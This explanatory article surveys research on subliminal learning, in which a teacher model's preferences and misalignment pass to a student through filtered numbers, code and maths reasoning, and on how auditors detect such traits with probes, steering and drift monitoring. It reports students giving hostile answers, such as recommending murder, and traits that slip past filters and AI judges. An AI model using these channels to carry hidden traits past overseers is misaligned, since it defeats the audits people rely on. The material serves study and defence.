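# How preferences acquired in training are encoded in a language model, and how auditors can find them after fine-tuning

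## How one model's preference can pass to another through unrelated data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. They often do this with text that another language model wrote, because it is cheap and they can filter it before use.

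In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the lists never mention owls. They use the term subliminal learning for cases where a model acquires another model's trait from data that does not visibly express that trait.

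The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Both usually start as copies of one base model, meaning the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study. (Elsewhere the phrase often means a model with no training in conversation at all.)

### A preference as a choice rate

To say that a program loves owls is to claim more than anyone has measured. What researchers do measure is a rate. A language model draws its answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can bring "owl" on one try and "dolphin" on the next. Ask for its favourite animal a few thousand times, count the owls, do the same with the base model, and subtract:

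shift = (student's rate of "owl") − (base model's rate of "owl")

The subtraction matters because models do not start out neutral. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, picks the owl 12% of the time without any owl training.

A trait, then, is any measurable tendency of a model, and a preference is a trait that consists in reliably favouring some options over others. Neither word implies feelings. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) works with the same kind of standard: give the teacher an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald", hide the instruction from the student, and see whether the student's probability of answering "emerald" goes up. (The probabilities of related answers can go up with it.)

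### Tokens, activations and two ways to change a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the model, the number 285 is one token or three. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ₜ is the score of token *t*, then

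P(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. No token ever has a probability of exactly zero, so an instruction about owls can make some number slightly likelier without leaving a mark that anyone would notice in a single reply. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gives an example: in a model with an owl prompt, the token "087" gains probability, though it stays improbable.

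Between the input and the scores lie the activations, the numbers that the model computes for the particular text in front of it. (The weights, by contrast, stay the same from one text to the next until somebody trains the model again.) In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, each token position carries a running list of numbers, usually thousands of them, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it:

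*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + (what layer *l* computes)

After the last layer an output matrix, the unembedding, turns the final list into the logits.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, and adding a fixed list *v* to it moves the point in a fixed direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering vector as a direction in the residual stream that shifts a model's behaviour toward a target trait when added to the activations. If *v* is a steering vector, replacing the activations *h* with *h* + *cv* while the model runs changes its outputs without retraining, and *c* sets the strength of the effect.

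Developers usually change a model's behaviour with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation, which the user normally does not see. It changes the model's activations but not its weights, so its effect ends when the developer deletes it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset and changes the weights by gradient descent. For each example, the training program measures the error from the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

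Nudging all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many people therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns an addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)·*BA*

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, and α is a scaling factor. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with rank *r* = 8 adjusts 16,000. But the addition can change that matrix's output along only eight directions, however long the training runs.

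Distillation is fine-tuning a student model to imitate data from a teacher model. In context distillation, the teacher is given a prompt and the student trains on the teacher's outputs without the prompt, so it learns to behave as if the prompt were there. The outputs normally show the behaviour. For example, a teacher told to be brief writes brief answers, and the student copies the brevity. The owl experiment is context distillation with every example of the behaviour removed from the data, so one would expect the student to have nothing to copy.

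### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) published the full account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* on 15 April. Their main experiment starts from GPT-4.1 nano. To make the teacher, they gave this model a system prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." and continues with an instruction to imbue its answers with this love. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies of the form "(285, 574, 384, ...)".

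The filter then kept only replies in a strict numerical format that allows just 16 different characters (digits, white space and basic punctuation). It removed 23% to 38% of the replies, depending on the teacher. The researchers drew 10,000 of the remaining replies at random for each teacher, so that every dataset was the same size.

The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt. The researchers trained it on the 10,000 examples ten times over, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then asked for its favorite animal in 50 wordings, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and collected 200 answers to each. The student answered "owl" 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

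Cloud and colleagues ran this experiment for five animals and five trees, and all ten students' preferences shifted toward their teachers'. They had chosen the ten partly from preliminary experiments, which might have made the effect look stronger than it was, so they repeated the test on 15 animals chosen in advance and got similar results. The error bars are based on five training runs per condition. The researchers warn against treating them as proof of the effect for any single animal, because that claim would need a correction for testing many animals at once. They treat each animal or tree as one replication of a general effect.

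Two controls rule out the explanation that ten rounds of training on numbers simply disturb a small model. Students of a teacher with no system prompt showed no comparable shift. Students whose teacher was prompted with a different animal did not choose the target animal more often than before, and often chose it less. The 2025 summary reports only the first control, along with a comparison to the base model. The *Nature* article adds the second, which is stronger evidence because those teachers differ from the owl teacher only in the animal. General ability fell slightly. A student of the eagle teacher lost four percentage points on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and language understanding.

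When the researchers shuffled the numbers, either within or across replies, the effect shrank strongly. The student therefore learns largely from the order of the numbers, and counting how often each number appears would miss much of what it learns from.

The result is less consistent in open models, whose weights anyone can download. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found large effects for a few animals, including cat, penguin and phoenix, but weak or negative effects for most. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B, the rate of naming the target animal rose by an average of 31% relative to its starting rate. It fell by 8% in students of an unprompted teacher and by 13% in students of teachers prompted with other animals. The team does not know why preferences for some animals fail to transfer.

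These weaker cases matter because most later research uses open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies models with open weights because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure. In a typical set-up, Blank and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 3 4B, the same prompt with cats in place of owls, 10,000 filtered number sequences, LoRA of rank 8 with α = 32, two passes through the data, and the same 50 questions.

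When a student model names the owl as its favourite animal more often, part of the shift may be a preference and part may be only a greater tendency to say "owl". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) objects that favourite-animal questions cannot separate the two. A reader who repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 nano tested this and posted the result under the forum copy of Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning*. The student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal 1.05% of the time, while the base model almost never did. This suggests that some of the shift is a greater tendency to say the word.

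That probably doesn't account for most of the effect, though, since one per cent is very little beside sixty. Blank and colleagues also write that a student of a cat-loving teacher will never answer "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues counted how often the students put the target into children's stories, and how often they chose it from a list of five as the subject of an essay. Most students moved toward their teachers on these tests too, but by less. Some replies contain more than the animal's name. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* quotes a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Together, these tests show that students choose and mention the animal more often in several formats. The main test was not designed to determine whether anything more like a settled preference lies behind this.

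### Other teachers, other data, worse traits

A preference can pass from teacher to student without a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also made teachers by fine-tuning the base model on the favourite-animal questions, with no prompt, and the preferences of these teachers' students shifted too. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the records of how the data was generated contain a suspicious prompt.

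Preferences can also pass through code. In a second series of experiments, the same teachers wrote short Python programs from templates, under instructions to avoid comments and unusual variable names. Code can contain any English word, so it needed more filtering than numbers did. The filter first dropped every reply that contained the target word (2.5% to 5.4% of them). GPT-4.1 then checked the rest for references to the animal, "however subtle", and flagged fewer than 1%. This left 10,814 programs for each teacher, and all the students trained on them again moved toward their teachers' preferences.

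The extension that drew the most attention replaced the preference for owls with misalignment, which here means a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user often gives hostile answers in conversations unrelated to code. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-4.1 in this way and used it as the teacher to write number sequences. In addition to applying the usual filter, they removed every reply containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, 911 and 187 (the California penal code's section on murder). They trained a new copy of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 of the remaining replies, then gave it eight harmless prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", and collected 200 answers to each. Another language model rated the answers.

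The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, while GPT-4.1 itself gave none. Students of two other teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. One of these teachers was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code as the first teacher, but with prompts that openly asked for it for teaching purposes. The latter is a good control because the two insecure-code teachers had learned to write the same programs and differed in little except whether they had become misaligned.

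The same misaligned teacher then solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning, which is closer to the training data developers use. The filter kept a solution only if the answer was correct and GPT-4.1 found no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. It removed 56% of this teacher's solutions, compared with 23% and 12% for the two control teachers. About 8% of the student's answers to the harmless prompts were still misaligned, and some recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

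An inherited trait may show most readily when the prompt resembles the student's training data, so testing with plain questions can underestimate it. In the misalignment tests, the researchers appended a line that made the question look more like the training data (for students trained on numbers, a request for about nine more words, one per line), and this increased the effect. In the Qwen tests, putting a few random numbers before the animal question made the results more consistent across animals.

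Not every trait passes from one model to another. One author said in the forum discussion that his team could not get "wealth seeking behavior" to transfer, and he doubted that a long password would. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that others have since transmitted certain capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). The *Nature* article leaves open which traits can pass and whether later training on harmless data removes them. It tests simple traits, and it acknowledges that its prompts are unlike the ways companies use their most advanced models.

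### Where the transmission fails

If the numbers contained hints about owls that the filter had missed, any competent model should be able to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues tested this by varying which models served as teacher and student. They first tried every combination of GPT-4o and the three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), and then paired the nano model with Qwen2.5-7B, with each serving as the other's teacher. They used only animals for which each of the two models could pass its preference to a copy of itself, so that the choice of animal could not explain a failure.

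Students took on the preference when their teacher was built from the same model, but generally not reliably when it was built from a different one. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed animal preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that these two share their initial weights and that the mini and nano models do not, which is consistent with transfer depending on shared initial weights. Shared initial weights are also central to a theorem in the same article. The 2025 summary says that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model, but the *Nature* abstract widens this to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher's data covered a wide enough range of topics.

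The researchers also tested whether the number sequences had the same effect without fine-tuning. They put the sequences in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt as examples, in various quantities up to the entire dataset, and then asked for its favourite animal. No quantity reliably raised the rate of "owl" answers, although fine-tuning on the same data had raised it from 12% to over 60%.

### What someone reading the data would find

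Auditors may miss a trait passed on this way if they use the natural check, which is to read the training data or have another model read it. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most frequent outputs by hand and asked a language model which trait lay behind a given sample. Neither method reliably detected the trait, and the language model's guesses were no better than chance. In the mathematics experiment, the judge meant to catch misaligned reasoning could barely distinguish the misaligned teacher's solutions from an aligned teacher's.

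In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters left meaningful references in the data. This is hard to rule out completely for code and written reasoning, because the filter there is itself a language model and may miss such references. It seems unlikely for the numbers. Sixteen characters leave little room for an allusion to owls, let alone to a particular species of tree, and a leftover allusion should also have worked on other models and inside a prompt, where the same data failed. Cloud replies in the same article that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot distinguish one trait's numbers from another's better than chance.

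The datasets must differ statistically, or the students could not have learned different animals from them, but the difference need not be one a reader would connect with an animal. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used no teacher model. Long and Paulo trained models on uniformly random numbers, left selected numbers out of the training signal, and report that this alone changed which animal the models named as their favourite. Their note is preliminary, and they are unsure why the method works. If the result holds, a dataset can push a model toward elephants even if no model with that preference generated it, and searching the text for mentions of elephants would not reveal the cause.

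## How a language model represents what it prefers

The owl experiment measures a preference with one kind of question and gets one rate, which is enough to show that a student has changed. To find the preference inside the model, researchers need scores for many options, so that they can check whether anything in the activations rises and falls with those scores.

### From choices to scores

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) derived such scores from a model's choices between two options. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In most experiments they gave the model each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two options, because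 some models favour one letter regardless of which option it labels.

They then give each option a utility, a number that is higher the more the model favours that option. Since answers vary from one try to the next, they treat the utility of option *x* as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The model picks *x* over *y* when the draw for *x* comes out higher, which happens with probability

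P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into about 84%, and a gap of −1 into about 16%. Maximum likelihood fitting looks for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable.

As an invented example, suppose a model compares three animals in pairs and answers 20 times for each pair. Setting every variance to ½ simplifies the arithmetic, because the square root then equals 1. Only the gaps between utilities matter, so we can give one animal, the snake, a utility of 0.

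| Pair | Observed choices | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| owl over dolphin | 14 of 20 (70%) | 69% |
| dolphin over snake | 16 of 20 (80%) | 79% |
| owl over snake | 18 of 20 (90%) | 91% |

Taken alone, the first row calls for a gap of 0.52 and the second for a gap of 0.84, which puts the owl 1.37 above the snake. But the third row calls for only 1.28. No three numbers satisfy all the rows exactly, so the fit looks for the best compromise. With *o* for the owl's utility and *d* for the dolphin's, it maximises

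Φ(*o* − *d*)¹⁴ Φ(*d* − *o*)⁶ · Φ(*d*)¹⁶ Φ(−*d*)⁴ · Φ(*o*)¹⁸ Φ(−*o*)²

and the maximum lies near *d* = 0.82 and *o* = 1.32.

Suppose the model picks the owl over the dolphin, the dolphin over the snake, and the snake over the owl, each in 18 of 20 answers. The best fit gives all three animals the same utility, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair, when the actual split is 90% to 10%. Auditors can therefore judge whether a model's choices follow one ranking by measuring how well the fitted utilities predict them.

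In the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the fit improved as the models grew larger and more capable, and circular choices fell below 1% in the largest ones. They conclude that these models have value systems. The fit alone doesn't establish this, since a ranking can summarise choices without causing them. But the method does find patterns that direct questions miss. GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked, yet its pairwise choices imply that it values them very differently.

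When GPT-4o has no firm preference between two options, it tends to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into a 50–50 split and improves the fit. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models use the letter to express indifference. But a plain bias toward one letter would average out in the same way if it appeared only when nothing else decided the answer, so the habit is harder to interpret.

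### Reading the scores from the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also report that a simple formula applied to a model's activations can predict the utilities, and does so more accurately in larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) extends this work using Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. In this study, the model sees two tasks and chooses which one to carry out, rather than comparing hypothetical states of the world. The pool of 6,000 tasks includes real requests from ChatGPT users, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

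After fitting a utility to every task, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the utility from the activations *x* at one layer:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in *x* by its weight in *w* and adds the results. The list *w* is also a direction in the residual stream, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They read the activations where the user's message ends, just before the model's reply.

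In Gemma, *w* has 5,376 entries but was fitted on only 4,000 tasks. A probe with more weights than examples can match its training data even if there is no real pattern to find, so it has to be judged by its predictions for unseen tasks. The fitting method, ridge regression, also penalises large weights, with the penalty set using 1,000 further tasks. On a separate 1,000 tasks, with utilities measured from an independent round of choices, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

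The probe might still be detecting a request's topic rather than how much the model values it. If a model likes writing stories and avoids harmful requests, a probe that only distinguishes stories from harmful requests will predict its choices fairly well. Gilg and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they left out one of 14 topics at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing topic, which lowered the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. Second, they trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers describing its content and has no access to the chat model's activations. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on the chat models did, and the gap was larger on unseen topics.

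These checks make the topic explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The encoder's probe was fitted to the same utilities, so it might also have learned something about value. In one test, at the end of the user's message, it separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did.

### Representing a thing and representing it as good

A better way to answer the sceptic is to keep the task fixed and change how much the model favours it. This relies on the distinction between representing a thing and representing it as good, which matters throughout the study of inherited preferences. A model represents ice cream when, for example, its activations register that a text is about ice cream or that ice cream is cold. It represents ice cream as good when something in its activations tracks how strongly it favours ice cream in the present context. Gilg and colleagues call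 the first kind of representation descriptive and the second evaluative; the shorter terms are concept and evaluation.

Their cheese prompts test whether the preference vector represents more than a concept. They added either "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt and had the model choose between tasks, some of them about cheese. Both sentences mention cheese, so a vector that represented only the concept should respond similarly to both. Instead, the vector's scores for the cheese tasks rose after "You adore cheese" and fell after "You hate cheese". For tasks on the subject named in the prompt, the change in the vector's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The result held for both models.

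The probe might only be matching the task against the instruction. To test this, Gilg and colleagues gave the model prompts that combined two preferences, such as loving mathematics and finding cheese tedious, and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt does not say which preference matters more. The probe still followed the shifts in the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score changed between the two versions. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

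As with the model that adores cheese, the difference between a teacher's activations with and without the prompt "You love owls" can represent both owls as a topic and a liking for them. The same is true of the teacher vector, which is the average shift that the prompt causes. A student could then learn the topic from the teacher without learning to like it.

Gilg and colleagues tested how the preference vector responds to a change of persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, and followed each request with a reply that fulfils it, presented as the model's own. They then read the preference vector at the end of the reply. Under Gemma's default persona, the helpful assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. With a prompt describing a man who takes pleasure in cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher. When the text encoder was given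 the same conversations, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the harmful versions still scored lower.

So the direction seems to follow what the current character favours, even when the assistant favours the opposite. But the sign changed only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the gap between harmful and harmless shrank without reversing. The encoder's scores for true and false statements also changed sign under a prompt telling the model to lie.

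### Steering a choice

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector affects choices. They added it to Gemma's residual stream at layer 23 over the words of one task (the steered task) and subtracted it over the words of the other. They scaled the change to a fraction *c* of the activations' usual length, with a negative *c* reversing the signs. The model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at *c* = −0.06 and about 99% of the time at *c* = +0.06. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector's effect was about as large for pairs with one harmful and one harmless task.

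The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a conversation at *c* = 0.05 raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

Gilg and colleagues extended the range from 0.05 to 0.06 after seeing the results, and some tasks appear both in the pairs they used for tuning and in the final test. Neither matters much for an effect this large, although they may make the endpoints look slightly better than they should. The failure to steer Qwen is more serious. The probe predicts utilities even better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering moved the choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and raising *c* as far as 2 did not help. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may make steering along a single direction harder. Even so, a direction that predicts a model's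 preferences won't necessarily change them when used for steering.

Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector's component from the activations at every token, and Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more of the choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model can choose without the preference vector because the computation is spread over many other directions. Adding the vector is still enough to change a choice. An auditor who deletes a suspicious direction and sees no change in behaviour has therefore not shown that the direction is irrelevant.

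There is also tentative evidence about where Gemma stores its choice. Steering on the words of a task works in layers 17 to 26. Gilg and colleagues also took a run with the two tasks in the opposite order and copied over its activations at the token that ends the user's message. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases, and copying a single layer worked best in layers 28 to 34. Gemma may therefore compute something about each task's value while processing its text, then store the resulting choice at the end of the message.

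### The same direction under another persona

Gilg and colleagues tested a probe trained on the assistant on six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the villain. It predicted each persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that the personas share some of the machinery for preferences. The villain's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the assistant's and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions, which is the right sign but still weak.

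The direction's effect also depends on the persona. Steering along it in open-ended conversation made the villain's answers more evil (from 3.1 to 4.9 on a rating scale), while the assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale. An auditor therefore needs to know which persona is active to infer what the model favours from a high reading.

All these personas came from prompts, whereas a student's preference is stored in its weights. The evidence on whether a probe still works after fine-tuning is mixed. With Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model beat the same comparison on eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. With Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a sadist that chose the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe trained on the sadist's own activations reached a correlation of 0.71, but the probe trained on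 the default assistant gave −0.10. Anyone who fits a probe to the base model should therefore check that it still works on the student, although this one failure does not show that probes generally break after fine-tuning.

### How training moves these directions

A quicker way to find a direction than measuring thousands of choices is to prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) call directions found this way persona vectors, and extract them for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They use the vectors to monitor, predict and reduce the changes in persona that fine-tuning causes.

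How well movement along such directions predicts behaviour is the subject of Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they compute

*d* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻‖

where *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the average activations under prompts for and against the trait, and the division gives *d* length 1. They take all seven directions from the model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations and compute the projection *h* · *d*, which is how far the average lies along *d*. Its change since the start measures the drift in that trait.

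They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fitted a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts, and tested it on three datasets not used to fit it. Of the 468 saved versions of the models, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The formula missed 1.8% of these and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it flagged the model by the time the rate of misaligned answers passed 6%.

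Drift alone is a poor warning sign, because harmless training causes it too. Training Llama and Gemma on school mathematics moved them in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama runs had drifted equally far along the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Telling them apart required all seven numbers. The method may also need recalibrating when the architecture or training method changes.

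*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of one Qwen model, each fine-tuned toward a different trait, and measures how each copy's average activations shifted on neutral prompts. About half the length of each shift came from a component common to all the copies. When the researchers removed this component, traits with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposite in the activations than random pairs. A model whose activations move away from a "caring" direction has therefore not necessarily become uncaring. The common shift is also a reason to include control students when testing whether students pick up their teachers' traits. Blank and colleagues found that students' activations came to point along their teachers' vectors, while the similarity for control students, whose teacher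 was unprompted, stayed near 0.1.

Projections can also screen data before training. An auditor runs each training example through the model, projects its activations onto the direction for a trait, and flags the examples that lie unusually far along it. This can catch examples that never mention the trait, such as lists of numbers. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that a defender can measure a state specific to a hidden trait on text the defender controls, and that projecting onto this state marks the tokens at risk of carrying the trait. The weakness is that the auditor needs a direction to project onto. An auditor who suspects a liking for owls can construct one, but without a particular suspicion the auditor has to try many directions, each of which will flag some innocent examples.

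Developers also train models on preferences deliberately, by showing them which replies are better. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six algorithms for this on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, the researchers subtract the activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one and train a linear probe to distinguish the result from the reverse subtraction. The probes did best in the early-middle or later-middle layers. KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected replies easier to tell apart, with KTO having the larger effect. PPO and SimPO changed little, while DPO and ORPO made the replies harder to tell apart on Llama and Qwen.

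Unlike the preference vector, these probes recover which reply the *dataset* marks as better, and a model can represent that without favouring such replies itself. Sinha and colleagues also didn't test any interventions, so their results don't show that the models use the information the probes recover. The two algorithms that lowered the probes' scores had different effects on behaviour. ORPO cut the Llama model's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, while DPO raised it slightly, to 6.45. A model's preferences can therefore become harder to read with a linear probe even when it behaves as well as before or slightly better.

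## What the teacher's prompt changes in its activations and outputs

A teacher with the prompt "You love cats" still has the base model's weights, so the prompt can affect its number sequences only by way of its activations. Blank and colleagues measured that effect by running each query through the model twice, once after the trait prompt and once after a neutral prompt. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first and averaging over the queries gives the teacher vector:

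*v* = average over *x* of [ *h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) ]

Here *x* is a query that asks for numbers, and *h* is the residual stream at one layer, read at the marker that opens the model's reply. At that point the model has processed the prompt and the query but hasn't written anything. Averaging over queries mostly removes the trait prompt's effects that are specific to one query and leaves the shift common to all of them.

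Different traits also share part of this shift, because all the vectors come from the same kind of query. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the shared part, each teacher vector still closely resembled the student vector for the same trait (the average shift that fine-tuning causes) but had almost nothing in common with the student vectors for other traits.

### Removing the vector and steering with it

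Any two prompts have an average difference in activations, so finding a teacher vector proves very little. The prompt might change the activations differently for each query, and the average change might not affect what the model writes.

Blank and colleagues left the cat prompt in place but removed the teacher vector from the activations while the model generated its number sequences. Students trained on these sequences picked up almost none of the usual liking for cats. The researchers then dropped the prompt, added the vector to the base model's activations, filtered out anything related to cats and trained students on the rest. These students named the cat much more often than the base model does, about 20 times as often in a set of runs with other LoRA settings.

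The results held for Python programs and for ordinary text paraphrased by a Llama model with a preference for tigers. They also held, less fully, for a teacher that had acquired a preference for cats from 400 questions and answers instead of a prompt. Its students reached a cat rate of only 19.2% after nine passes through the data. Steering with the vector reproduced half of that preference, and removing the vector still prevented the transfer.

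The best layer and strength for steering differed between experiments. For example, Qwen's were layer 23 and strength 3, while Gemma's were layer 28 and strength 0.5. So adding the vector at a suitable layer and strength can substitute for the prompt, but the prompt itself may not work by adding the vector at that layer and strength. The removal test is more informative here because the prompt was present and working as it normally does.

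The removal result is compatible with Gilg and colleagues' finding that Gemma's choices hardly changed without the preference vector. The teacher vector is the average effect of the prompt under study, so removing it takes away much more of what that prompt does.

### Which animals transfer

Cloud and colleagues could not explain why preferences for some animals fail to pass to the student. The teacher vector can help predict these failures. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with that animal's teacher vector and recorded the highest rate at which the model named the animal. They also trained a student on numbers from a teacher with the corresponding prompt and measured how often the student named the animal. The two rates tended to rise together (ρ = 0.752). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never made the model name the animal, and the students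 didn't learn to name it either.

The peacock was an exception. The steered model named it often, but students showed no preference for it after the usual two passes through the data. After ten passes, students named it about as often as the steered model did. This suggests that the vector indicates what a student can eventually learn, and that some preferences take longer to appear. But the extra passes complicate the comparison, since Blank and colleagues also report less clear results for Qwen after ten passes.

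Steering can also produce a false positive, because a strong enough vector makes the model name the animal in answer to every question, including those about its *least* favourite animal. When Blank and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B (a model from the Allen Institute for AI), they therefore counted only settings in which the model named the target animal in answer to fewer than 10% of these negative questions. Steering predicted transfer on these models too.

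Their explanation is that a model represents some animals too weakly for the average shift to carry much information about them. The prompt still produces a teacher vector, and the student can learn it, but the vector does not make either model name the animal. The sample is only sixteen animals, and a correlation of 0.75 leaves room for other causes. But the test doesn't require a student, so a developer could use it to estimate in advance which suspected traits a model can pass on.

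### Why filtering removes only part of the effect

The teacher vector comes from a prompt about cats, and it changes the digits in a list of numbers. To see how it can do both, recall that the unembedding turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. Each token *t* has its own row *u*ₜ in that matrix, and its score is

*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ · *h*

In the simplest case, the vector is added just before this step. Ignoring the rescaling that models apply there, adding *cv* to *h* changes the score of token *t* by *c*(*u*ₜ · *v*). For the token "cat" this number is large, because the model had to learn to connect its representation of cats with the word. For the digit 7, there is no reason for it to be either large or exactly zero. Its size and sign depend on the row that training happened to produce for 7. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform it first, which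 makes its effect on the digits even harder to predict from its meaning.

So the same vector has meaningful effects, such as a readiness to name cats, and effects peculiar to the model, such as a slight excess of 7s after a 4. A filter can look for the meaningful effects. Blank and colleagues used a very strict one, asking another language model to flag even a 9 (for nine lives), a 24 (for whiskers), or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. No filter of this kind can remove the excess of 7s, because 7 is connected to cats only inside that one model.

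Blank and colleagues tested the second half of this explanation by measuring how well a steered model predicts text. If a vector captures what a prompt did to some text, adding the vector should make the text more predictable. They extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) separately from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, then had each model score both models' text while steered with its own vector. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

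Steering OLMo toward a trait made it no better or worse at predicting text in which Qwen openly expresses that trait. If the two models shared the meaningful effects, steering should have helped. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the effects on numbers are specific to each model, but gives little support to the claim that both models share the meaningful effects.

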